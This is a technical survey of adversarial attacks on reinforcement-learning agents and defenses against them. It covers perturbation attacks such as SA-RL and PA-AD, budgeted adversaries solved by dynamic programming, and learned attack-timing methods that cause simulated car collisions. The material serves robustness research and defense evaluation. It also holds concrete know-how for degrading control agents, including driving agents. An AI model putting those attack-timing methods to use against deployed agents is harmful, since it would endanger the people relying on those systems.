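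The researchers also trained agents against this adversary. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the agent and the adversary in turns, as RARL does. They tried it with an ordinary network and with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Under the strongest of six attacks, using the LSTM raised ATLA's return from 2,213 to 3,219 on Walker2d and from 33 to 716 on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 state variables. Without adversarial training, the LSTM helped little, and on HalfCheetah it lowered the return. Adding the SA-Reg penalty to ATLA with the LSTM gave the best result on all four tasks, including 3,765 on Ant.

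SA-RL has to choose an entire observation at every step, which is difficult when the observation is an image. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divide the work in an attack called PA-AD:

- **The director** learns by reinforcement learning how the agent's behavior should change. Against a deterministic agent with a few possible actions, it names the action the agent should take. Against a randomizing agent, it gives a direction in which to shift the action probabilities.
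- **The actor** doesn't learn. It searches B(s) for the observation that pushes the agent furthest in that direction.

In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all possible images. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director paired with a perfect actor is still a best possible adversary, because any set of policies the adversary can induce has a worst policy on its outer boundary, where the agent's behavior can't move any further in the same direction. In practice both are approximate, and unlike SA-RL, the actor needs access to the agent's network.

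On Pong, PA-AD reduced an agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, by changing pixel values by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same amount of training, SA-RL reduced it only to 20. The next table shows the results of successive attacks on Ant. The ATLA agent uses an LSTM and the SA-Reg penalty, and PA-ATLA uses alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Robust Sarsa (2020) | SA-RL (2021) | PA-AD (2021) |
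|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5687 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |
| SA-Reg | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |
| ATLA | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5469 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

SA-Reg and ATLA looked robust until someone trained a better adversary. An agent's return under a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case return.

### How the defenses compare now

The broadest recent comparison is in the two papers by Andam and colleagues, who trained 2,328 adversaries for each agent with various settings and random seeds: 1,296 of the PA-AD type, 600 of the SA-RL type and 432 of the Robust Sarsa type. Earlier papers typically used 30 to 216.

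The larger number matters because the settings that produce a strong adversary differ from agent to agent. The researchers attacked six defenses with the same 432 versions of PA-AD, and the strongest 5% against each defense overlapped very little. An agent can therefore look robust only because nobody tuned an attack against it.

The comparison covers several newer defenses. Radial trains the agent on the most pessimistic action probabilities that the adversary could cause, and WocaR-RL adds a network that estimates the return under attack. Advis estimates that return from undisturbed episodes by giving more weight to those whose actions would be more likely under attack. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial adjust their penalties during training, strengthening them whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen share of the return.

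Each cell below gives the undisturbed return, followed by the lowest return under any of the three types of attack.

| Defense | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| Radial | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
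| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |

On HalfCheetah, the best defense loses only 4% of its return under attack. Hopper is still hard to defend, and the highest return under attack there, 1,569, is less than half of what the SA-Reg agent earns undisturbed. The SA-Reg penalty is unreliable on its own but valuable when combined with another defense. Adding it to WocaR-RL raises the return on HalfCheetah from −89 to 4,397.

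Alternating training does poorly in this table, but Andam and colleagues tested each method by itself, so their ATLA agents had neither the LSTM nor the SA-Reg penalty used in the combination that did best in 2021. The table is therefore evidence only against alternating training on its own.

The ranking of the attacks also changed. Against the first six defenses in the table, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. PA-AD can provably represent the best adversary, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

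These numbers warrant some caution because the two papers share baseline results and the same three researchers designed Advis and the RaC methods. The researchers also used performance under attack to choose which agents to report. Returns vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 2,100 for the SA-Reg agent on Walker2d under its worst attack.

Which method ranks higher also depends on how the results are summarized. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg against the single worst adversary, but SA-Reg does better when the results are averaged over more than the worst 2% of adversaries.

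### Adding a count budget

B(s) limits the size of each perturbation but not the number of perturbations, so every adversary in these comparisons may act at every step. An adversary can show the agent the true state if B(s) contains it, but has no reason to unless that is the most harmful state to show. Sun and colleagues use attack "budget" to mean ε, the size limit.

If the adversary may instead falsify at most Γ observations per episode, its best choice depends on the remaining budget k, which violates the assumption that ν is a function of s alone. Zhang and colleagues left such adversaries to future work, but adding the budget to the state, as Grand-Clément does, works here too. In state (s, k), the adversary can show the agent any observation in B(s) if k is above zero and must show s if k is zero. Each false observation lowers k by one. Against a fixed agent, this is again an ordinary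 MDP, with Γ + 1 times as many states, and a recursion over k solves it.

The agent observes neither s nor k, which gives it another reason to use memory. If it can infer from past observations that the adversary has already corrupted Γ of them, it can treat every later observation as accurate.

The bound on lost value also changes. One false observation shifts the action probabilities by at most D, and the returns that follow different actions differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). Each perturbation therefore reduces the value by at most 2R_max·D/(1 − γ), and Γ perturbations reduce it by at most Γ times that. The corrected bound for an unlimited number of perturbations has 1/(1 − γ) in place of Γ, so with γ = 0.99 and a budget of five, the bound for the limited adversary is 20 times smaller.

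Limiting the adversary's budget can reverse the ranking of policies. In the ring, the policy that is perfect without an adversary loses exactly 1, before discounting, for each false observation, wherever it occurs. An adversary with a budget of five does the most damage by using it immediately, before discounting shrinks the losses, and this reduces the return from 100 to 95.1. The best memoryless policy against an unlimited adversary earns only 60.7 from S₁. An agent that used this policy to guard against just five attacks would give up more than a third of its return.

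SA-Reg has a related weakness because it penalizes a given change in behavior equally in every state the agent visits. An adversary that can make only a few perturbations would save them for states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. WocaR-RL's design addresses this by giving more weight to states where the worst action would lose the most reward, although Andam and colleagues report that its published code omits these weights.

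Certificates like the one for Pong hold under any count budget, because an adversary that can't change the agent's action at any step also can't change it at five steps of its choosing. The attacked returns in the tables are a weaker guide to attacks with a count budget, because they come from adversaries that didn't have to choose when to attack. They don't show which defense would hold up best against a few well-timed perturbations.

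## How is the best moment to spend a limited number of perturbations calculated?

An adversary with a limited number of perturbations has to compare the damage it can do now with the damage it might do later. If the agent is fixed and the adversary knows how the task works, it can make this comparison exactly with dynamic programming, which solves the last step of the episode first and works backward.

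### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Suppose the task is in state s with n steps left, counting the current one, and the adversary still has k perturbations. Two quantities describe its options:

- **N(s, n, j)** is the agent's expected return from here on if nothing disturbs the current step and the adversary has j perturbations afterwards.
- **P(s, n, j)** is the agent's expected return if the adversary makes its most damaging perturbation now and has j left afterwards.

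Both assume that the adversary plays optimally from the next step on. Waiting keeps all k perturbations, and acting leaves k − 1. The adversary picks whichever option gives the agent less, so the agent's expected return is

V(s, n, k) = min{ N(s, n, k), P(s, n, k − 1) }

When k is 0, only N(s, n, 0) remains. N and P are each the expected reward for this step plus γ times the expected V of the next state, with n − 1 steps left. Since V is 0 once the episode is over, a computer can fill in all the values for n = 1, then n = 2, and so on.

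The adversary should perturb if P(s, n, k − 1) is no larger than N(s, n, k). Subtracting both from N(s, n, k − 1) gives the rule a more useful form:

N(s, n, k − 1) − P(s, n, k − 1) ≥ N(s, n, k − 1) − N(s, n, k)

The left side is the damage available now. The right side is the value of keeping the perturbation, which is how much further the agent's return would fall if the adversary had k perturbations for the later steps instead of k − 1. The adversary uses this value as a threshold and perturbs when the damage available now is at least as large.

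The damage on the left includes all later consequences of the perturbation, so a push that topples a pole ten steps later counts in full, even if the agent loses no reward on the current step.

The calculation takes little computation for a small task. With 100 steps and a budget of five, it covers 600 combinations of n and k for each state, compared with more than 75 million possible schedules.

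In the three-state example from the beginning, a swap in s₀ lowers the agent's return by 0.9. If the adversary waits until the next visit to s₀, two steps later, discounting reduces the damage to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The adversary therefore swaps at once, which explains the return of 3.84 given earlier.

### A worked example

Waiting becomes worthwhile when some moments are much better than others. Suppose the damage available at each step is 0, 4 or 10, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversary sees the current value before it decides whether to attack, but doesn't know later values. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that there is no discounting and that the adversary's actions don't affect later values.

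With one perturbation and one step left, the adversary has no reason to wait. It uses the perturbation on whatever opportunity that step offers, for an average gain of 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2.

With two steps left, keeping the perturbation is worth 3.2. The adversary therefore waits if it sees a 0 and acts if it sees a 4 or a 10, which gives an average of 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8.

With three steps left, keeping the perturbation is worth 4.8, so the adversary no longer uses it on a 4, only on a 10. The average is then 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.84. The table continues the calculation and adds an adversary with two perturbations.

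| Steps left | One perturbation: threshold | One perturbation: expected damage | Two perturbations: threshold | Two perturbations: expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.84 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 5.84 | 6.67 | 2.96 | 10.52 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 7.34 | 3.85 | 11.80 |

With three steps left, an adversary with one perturbation passes up an opportunity worth 4, because saving the perturbation for the last two steps is worth 4.8 on average. An adversary with two perturbations takes the 4. If it saved both, it would have to use them on the last two steps, whatever their values, for an average total of 6.4. That is only 1.6 more than it would get on average from saving one, so it gains more by using the other now.

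Each additional perturbation adds less to the expected damage. Over five steps, the first adds 7.34, the second 4.46, the third 2.86, the fourth 1.14 and the fifth 0.20.

The next table compares the optimal rule with simpler ones, for one perturbation and five steps.

| When the adversary acts | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| At a random step | 3.2 |
| At the first figure above 0 | 6.20 |
| At the first 10, and never otherwise | 6.72 |
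| Optimal rule | 7.34 |
| At the best step, if it knew all five figures in advance | 7.91 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from not wasting the perturbation on a step where it does no harm. Waiting for a more damaging step adds less, but it would matter more if the most damaging steps were more extreme. If the largest figure were 100 instead of 10, acting at the first figure above 0 would yield about 41, and the optimal rule would yield about 68.

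Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this kind of calculation for adversaries that falsify observations in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*. Two attackers face two victims, which move among three locations on a circle for five steps. Each attacker starts with a budget of 10 units, and each attack uses between 1 and 3 units, depending on the attacker and the victim. The state includes each attacker's remaining budget.

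Under optimal attacks, the victims collected about 51% of their undisturbed reward and about 61% of their reward under random attacks. The random attackers chose their timing, victims and false observations at random, so the difference isn't due to timing alone.

### The 2012 model and its solvable versions

The recursion goes back to *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, in which Mannor and colleagues studied unreliable estimates rather than attacks. A planner usually has only estimates of a task's rewards and transition probabilities. Earlier robust methods assumed the worst possible error in every state at once, which leads to very cautious plans. They instead let an imaginary opponent, Nature, make the model deviate from the estimates at most D times.

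In the non-adaptive version, Nature chooses up to D states in advance and fixes their true parameters for the whole run. The agent doesn't learn which states they are. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large task. The problem remains NP-hard even if the parameters of each state can vary only along a line between two points. But if only the rewards are uncertain, it can be solved in polynomial time for the usual kinds of uncertainty set.

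In the adaptive version, Nature decides during the run, and the limit applies to the number of steps with a deviation. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a single deviation in either would lower the agent's return by 10. An adaptive Nature sees which state the agent reaches before deviating, so it always lowers the return by 10, while a non-adaptive Nature has to choose one of the two states in advance and lowers it by 5 on average.

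Although this Nature is stronger, the adaptive version is easier to solve because the problem breaks up into single steps. The agent now optimizes as well, so the recursion gains a maximum over its actions:

V(s, n, k) = max over a of min{ N(s, a, n, k), P(s, a, n, k − 1) }

Here N and P also depend on the agent's action a, and Nature decides whether to deviate after seeing that action.

Mannor and colleagues extend the adaptive version in three ways:

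- **No fixed end:** the same recursion works for an endless task with discounted rewards. The remaining budget is still part of the state, but the number of steps left is not.
- **Discounted deviations:** a deviation at step t uses only βᵗ⁻¹ of the budget, where β is at most 1. The remaining budget is then no longer a whole number, so the solution has to approximate it on a grid.
- **Partial deviations:** a small change to the model uses a small part of the budget. This also requires a grid.

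If deviations are discounted, an adversary can make many more of them by waiting. With β = 0.9, a budget of 1 allows one deviation at the first step, or two if the adversary waits until the eighth. From the 23rd step, it allows a deviation at every step forever, so a designer who wants a firm cap should count deviations without discounting them.

### What the agent has to see

The adaptive version assumes that the agent learns after each step whether the model deviated. Mannor and colleagues consider this realistic when an outside signal reveals the deviation, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash, or when the deviation produces results that would otherwise be very rare, such as the rushes at the simulated shop. Since the agent might occasionally mistake ordinary bad luck for a deviation, they suggest planning for one or two more deviations than expected.

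Grand-Clément calls this assumption a significant departure from standard robust MDPs, where the agent sees only states and its own actions. The restatement in those 2026 notes makes the role of the count explicit. It turns the problem into a game on stacked copies of the state space, with one level for each possible number of deviations so far. At every step:

1. The agent sees the state and the level, and picks an action.
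2. The adversary sees the action and either leaves the transition probabilities alone or changes them.
3. The next state follows from those probabilities. The game stays on the same level if the adversary left them alone and moves to the next level if it changed them.

On the last level the adversary has used up its budget, so the agent faces the ordinary task. Because the players take turns and both see everything, each has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state, the level and, for the adversary, the agent's action.

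The construction works because history affects the future only through the number of deviations left. Grand-Clément also describes a generalization, k-rectangularity, that covers any finite-horizon problem where the past can leave only a limited number of different sets of future possibilities. A budget of K deviations gives K + 1 such sets, one for each possible number of deviations left, from 0 to K.

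The earlier choice between a short and a long route shows why it helps an agent to know how many perturbations the adversary has left. The short route gives a reward of 1 unless the adversary strikes, and the long one always gives 0.8. If the agent knows that the adversary has used its only perturbation, it can switch to the short route and get 1 on every later trip. Without that knowledge, it has to keep taking the long route or risk a strike on the short one.

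None of this affects an attack on a fixed agent, because only the adversary has to track its budget, and it always knows what it has spent. The approach also extends to teams of agents that face a fixed number of attacks.

### Putting a price on each perturbation

An adversary that is penalized for each perturbation doesn't need to track its budget. Suppose it may use at most Γ perturbations per episode on average. The standard way to handle such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which serves as the penalty per perturbation. The adversary maximizes the damage minus λ times the number of perturbations, and the designer adjusts λ until the average number per episode is Γ.

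In the worked example, any penalty between 4 and 10 per perturbation makes the adversary perturb only at steps where it can do 10 damage. Over five steps, it perturbs once on average and does an average of 10 damage, more than the 7.34 possible with a hard cap of one perturbation per episode. It can do more because the number of perturbations varies, with none in 33% of episodes, one in 41% and at least two in 26%. If a hard cap stops it after its first perturbation, the average damage drops to 6.72, below the 7.34 that the optimal rule achieves under the same cap.

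The threshold in the recursion also acts as a penalty on each perturbation, but it changes during the episode. For an adversary with one perturbation, it falls from 6.67 at the first of five steps to 0 at the last. At any step, it is higher if fewer perturbations remain. A fixed penalty can't reproduce these changes, so an adversary that trains with one and then runs under a cap may use its budget badly.

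### Learning when to intervene

The recursion requires a complete model of the task and a table of its states. When these aren't available, a reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn the same decision from experience. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing Is Everything*, developed such a method, LICRA, for an agent that incurs a penalty whenever it acts, such as a trader who pays a fee for every transaction.

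LICRA trains two policies. One proposes an action, and the other decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. The second policy should approve the action if the expected return from acting now, minus the cost of acting, is at least the expected return from waiting. This "obstacle condition" is the threshold rule with a cost in place of the value of a saved perturbation.

When the number of actions has a hard limit, LICRA includes the number of actions left as part of the state and imposes a large penalty for exceeding the limit. The researchers prove that the best policy then depends only on the original state and the number of actions left, and that applying the recursion repeatedly finds this policy.

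A small grid task shows why doing nothing can be the best choice. The agent starts in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid, has to reach the opposite corner and receives a penalty of 1 for every move, however long. Wind near the start pushes it diagonally towards the goal, one cell per step. The best plan is to wait for two steps and then jump the rest of the way in one move.

In a driving task, the car lost reward for going too slowly in any of three zones, and the amount differed by zone. As the researchers raised the penalty for accelerating, LICRA mainly kept the car's speed up in the zone where going too slowly lost the most reward.

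In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, two versions of LICRA averaged 98.0 and 58.8, compared with 61.2 for the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) and 49.8 for another, proximal policy optimization (PPO). LICRA also did best when there was no penalty for acting, so some of its advantage comes from splitting the decision in two rather than from taking fewer actions.

LICRA could train an adversary with few changes. The adversary would wait by choosing to do nothing, and its reward would be the negative of the agent's. The LICRA paper mentions adversarial training as a possible extension but doesn't test it.

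A later method, MINT, includes the remaining budget in the state and removes any action that would exceed it. Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, tested it in 1,000-step episodes on a version of the HalfCheetah robot with two controls, one with an immediate effect and one with a lingering effect. They compared it with a standard policy whose state also includes the remaining budget but which sets both controls at the same time.

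| Budget | MINT's return | Standard policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 196.5 | 29.4 |
| Unlimited | 1650 | 1676 |

The standard policy uses two units of budget whenever it acts, so it can act on only half as many steps. An adversary with a single kind of perturbation wouldn't have this problem, so the results may overstate how much a separate timing policy would help it. None of the differences under a limited budget is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

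The same experiments also compared a hard cap with a Lagrangian penalty. In an inventory task with a budget of 60 interventions, PPO had an average return of −294 with the cap and −1,874 with the penalty. The penalty discouraged orders that the shop needed, and the shop met only 61% of demand, compared with 99% under the cap. The result comes from five training runs that varied a great deal, but it supports building a hard limit into the available actions.

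### A budget that multiplies probabilities

A budget can limit how much the adversary changes probabilities rather than how many perturbations it makes. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), the adversary can multiply the probability of each possible next state by some factor, as long as the probabilities still add to 1. The product of these factors along any path through the task may not exceed a budget η.

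Chow and colleagues prove that when this budget is η, a fixed policy's expected return against the worst adversary equals its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 1/η. CVaR at level α, a risk measure from finance, is the policy's average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

For example, suppose a robot takes two steps and has a 10% chance of slipping at each. It slips twice in 1% of runs and once in 18%. The worst 10% of runs therefore consists of the 1% with two slips and another 9% with one, which together average 1.1 slips. An adversary with η = 10 can produce the same average by raising the chance of a slip at the first step from 10% to 100%. That uses the whole budget, so the second step keeps its usual 10% chance. Saving the budget for the second step gives the same average.

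Every perturbation uses one unit of a count budget, whatever it does, whereas under Chow and colleagues' budget, forcing an event that has probability p uses a factor of 1/p. With η = 100, the adversary can force one event with a 1% chance or two with a 10% chance each. It can't force an impossible event, and it has no power in a task without randomness. Chow and colleagues compare their budget to the 2012 limit on deviations because taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, and both limits prevent the worst from happening at every step.

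*ACReL* uses this budget to train an agent and an adversary together. After each step, the program divides the remaining budget by the factor by which the adversary multiplied the probability of the outcome that occurred. The budget therefore shrinks if the adversary made that outcome more likely and grows if the adversary made it less likely. If both sides reach equilibrium, the agent's policy has the best possible CVaR at level 1/η. The proof that training reaches equilibrium assumes smooth and convex rewards and transitions, which few real tasks have.

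The method was tested on the lava grid described earlier. The agent loses 0.035 per step and gets 1 for reaching the goal or −1 for falling into the lava. One move in ten is random. Agents trained against adversaries with budgets of 25 and 100 learned to stay further from the lava than agents trained without an adversary. Training failed to produce a useful policy in 4 of 30 runs, compared with 14 of 30 for a leading CVaR method given the same amount of experience.

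In two of the three episodes described earlier, the adversary spent its whole budget at the start, and in the third it kept some in reserve. Spending early makes sense because the starting point is next to the lava. One of the two early attacks failed, but that doesn't necessarily mean the timing was bad, since the adversary may have made a fall more likely without guaranteeing it.

The pattern also appears in averages over 300,000 episodes. The adversary is most active at the start. When it has a large budget and the agent is far from both the lava and the goal, it makes random moves rarer than usual. The researchers interpret this as a way to recover budget for later. But under their update rule, the expected budget after a step is never higher than the budget before it. Making random moves rarer uses a little budget on most steps and returns a larger amount only when a random move happens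 anyway. The adversary may instead be helping the agent reach the last dangerous stretch.

### Where the recursion breaks down

Chow and colleagues also proposed a recursion for finding the policy with the best CVaR. The recursion adds the current risk level, which is the inverse of the remaining multiplicative budget, to the state, and the agent's action can depend on it. Many later papers adopted this method. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return the wrong policy, however fine the grid of risk levels, although it correctly evaluates a fixed policy.

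A small example shows the error. Half the time, the agent receives 2. The other half, it chooses between a certain 1 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 4. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 1 whichever option it picks, but the recursion gives 4/3. This is because the recursion lets the adversary divide its budget between the two branches before the agent chooses, so the agent can pick the option that suits the division. The certain 1 is better if the adversary has put much of its budget into the branch with the choice, and the coin toss is better if it has put in little.

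In reality the agent faces only random disturbances, not an adversary, so there is no remaining budget for it to observe. The 2012 model avoids the error because its agent sees each deviation. A designer can therefore use the remaining budget to plan an attack on a fixed agent, but can give this information to a learning agent only if the agent will also have it when deployed.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes another side effect. If the adversary makes one outcome certain, the others have a probability of zero. When one of them occurs anyway, the update divides by zero, and the agent plans for the rest of the run as if the adversary were all-powerful. The paper proposes maximizing the ordinary expected return from that point, which keeps the CVaR optimal.

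In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025), who had earlier worked on ACReL, examine why the recursion fails. They prove that in some tasks no single policy that depends on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

ACReL's equilibrium result still holds, because its agent doesn't observe the budget. Its experimental results are less certain, because the supposedly optimal paths in the lava grid came from the 2015 method. An agent that matches those paths doesn't necessarily have the best CVaR.

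## How do adversaries find the damaging moments in practice?

The exact rule from the previous section compares the damage an adversary can do now with the value of keeping the perturbation for later. Computing these two quantities is impractical in an Atari game or a driving simulator because there are too many states, so practical attacks estimate them or use something easier to measure. The simplest methods use only the current frame. Others predict a few steps ahead or learn from whole episodes.

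### Fixed intervals and value thresholds

The simplest schedule perturbs every nth frame. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried this on an agent that plays Pong. They perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, and the attack was not very effective.

They then used the agent's own value estimate to time the perturbations. The agent was trained with A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together. The adversary perturbed a frame only if the agent's value estimate for it was above 1.4, because a high value suggests that the agent is about to score. This did much more damage with nearly the same number of perturbations, about 120 per episode, so the improvement came from the timing.

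However, a high value doesn't mean that the agent's next decision matters. In the three-state example, an adversary with a threshold of 5 would perturb only in G, which has the highest value but where a swap has no effect. It would never perturb in s₀, where a swap does harm. In Pong, a value threshold may also miss moments when the agent is in trouble and one wrong move would lose the point.

Disturbing an agent at fixed intervals is still useful for testing. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, perturbs every nth frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilizes an agent.

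### The preference gap

Lin and colleagues write the adversary's problem as an optimization over an episode of L steps:

minimize R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L), subject to bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here R is the agent's expected return, and the adversary chooses both the schedule b and the perturbations δ. The problem is a mixed integer program because each entry of b is 0 or 1, while the perturbations can vary continuously. There are too many schedules to search, so the researchers use one heuristic to decide when to attack and another to decide how.

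For the timing, they measure how strongly the agent prefers its favorite action to its least favorite:

c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

If c(s) is at least β, a threshold set in advance, the adversary perturbs the frame to try to make the agent take its least favorite action. If a Pong agent gives its three moves probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, c is 0.01 and the adversary waits. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, c is 0.97 and it probably attacks. This rule assumes that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only when the choice matters.

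Some agents, such as those trained with the DQN algorithm, estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action instead of a probability. Lin and colleagues convert these values into probabilities proportional to e^Q(s, a). With two actions, a difference of 0.1 in value gives c = 0.05, a difference of 5 gives c = 0.99, and a difference of 50 gives a c of almost exactly 1. The score is therefore nearly the same for a serious mistake and a catastrophic one.

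In tests on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games (Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command), attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward, on average, as much as attacking all of them. The threshold β controls the number of attacks only indirectly. With a hard cap of Γ attacks, an adversary following this rule would use up its budget on the first Γ steps that pass the threshold, even if better opportunities came later.

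### Predicting the consequences

The same 2017 paper also describes an attack that plans ahead to lure the agent into a chosen state. A video-prediction model forecasts the screen that would follow different sequences of actions. The adversary picks the sequence that ends closest to the target, induces the agent to take the first action, then plans again. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. This attack perturbs every step on the way to the target, so it doesn't involve choosing when to attack.

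*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses prediction to decide when to attack. At each step, its "critical point attack" does the following:

1. Predict the state M steps from now if nothing disturbs the agent.
2. For every possible sequence of N wrong actions starting now, predict the state M steps from now.
3. Compare each of these states with the undisturbed one, using a measure of danger that the designer has chosen for the task.
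4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, induce those N actions. Otherwise, wait one step and repeat.

In the racing simulator TORCS, the researchers measured danger by the car's distance from the center of the road. One wrong steering action is enough to cause a crash, but the effect takes a few steps to appear, so they set N to 1 and M to 3. The adversary compares 200 steering angles at every step. Attacks carried out in the simulator showed that the method had identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

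N is 2 in Pong and in Breakout, where the player also hits a ball with a paddle, because the paddle can still reach the ball after one wrong move. The table shows how many perturbed steps each method needed for a successful attack. The last column gives the results for a learned attack from the same paper, described below.

| Task | Preference gap | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
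| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| InvertedPendulum | not applicable | not reported | 2 |
| Hopper | not applicable | not reported | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | not applicable | not reported | 5 |
| Walker2d | not applicable | not reported | 3 |

The Atari counts seem to be for a single point or life, since the six steps in Pong are 9% of the total, which implies only about 67 steps. The preference gap doesn't apply to the four robot tasks because it needs a finite list of actions to compare. For the comparison in TORCS, the researchers trained a separate agent with seven steering positions.

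The preference gap measures how sure the agent is of its choice, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do or whether the agent could recover. In TORCS, the 80 attacks take up 20% of a 400-step episode, and many of them come while the car is driving along a straight road. The agent earns a lot of reward there by going fast along the center, so it strongly prefers to steer straight. But a wrong turn of the wheel does little harm, because the agent can correct it on the next step. Near a corner the car is less stable, and one wrong action can make it crash.

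The critical point attack takes recovery into account because it predicts what the agent will do after the perturbation. But its designer must know what danger looks like in each task. The researchers tried using predicted reward instead, but the predictions became inaccurate over more steps. The attack also takes time to compute, and *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) points out that an attacker may have only the short gap between the agent's observation and its action. The critical point attack's threshold is also fixed, so it doesn't rise when the adversary has few perturbations left.

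### Learning when and how to attack

Li and colleagues object that rules for picking critical points ignore long-term reward. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can account for it without a model of the task or a hand-designed measure of danger, because its own reward reflects what happens later in the episode.

The antagonist attack in the table uses the network introduced earlier, which outputs a score and a target action. It can attack at most N times per episode, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The researchers trained separate antagonists with N from 1 to 5 and looked for the smallest N that reduced the agent's return significantly. They didn't define "significantly", so the counts for different robots aren't strictly comparable. In Pong and Breakout, the antagonist needs one more step than the critical point attack, which the researchers attribute to the antagonist's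 lack of domain knowledge.

The antagonist's decision doesn't depend on the remaining budget, although the decision in the exact solution does. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its adversary the number of attacks remaining and the action the agent is about to take.

The test used simulated cars turning left across traffic at an intersection without lights. The driving agent controls only its car's acceleration, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent earns reward for speed, so an adversary trained on the negative of the agent's reward might simply learn to slow the car down.

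The researchers attacked four driving agents, including one designed for safety, and used two techniques to generate the false observations. The adversary caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, with an average of 2.0 to 3.4 attacks. A version that attacked at every step caused collisions in 79% to 100% of episodes, with an average of 17 to 23 attacks. The agents crashed in 0% to 20% of episodes without attacks.

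So most of the attacks in the unlimited version were unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show how much the learned timing contributed, though, because it didn't include an adversary that makes equally few attacks at random moments. The random baseline attacks at nearly every step and chooses the wrong actions at random.

Against the agent designed for safety, raising the training cap from 5 to 10 attacks increased the collision rate from 86% to 94%, even though the adversary still made only about three attacks per episode. The researchers suggest that a larger cap lets the adversary explore more situations while it learns.

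### Delaying a sensor

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) tests timing more directly. Its adversary delays either a car's camera image or its numerical data on speed and route, by replacing the current reading with the one from ten steps earlier. Every reading is genuine, but the two sensors' readings no longer come from the same moment. The adversary learns when to act and which sensor to delay, with a budget of 30 perturbations in an episode of at most 50 steps.

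The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, and DARRL is a method for training driving agents to withstand false observations. The last column is for a driving agent built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text.

| Adversary | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
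| Delays one random sensor at random steps | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Delays both sensors at random steps | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Alters sensor readings at learned steps | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 | 2 |
| Delays a chosen sensor at learned steps (STA) | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 62 |

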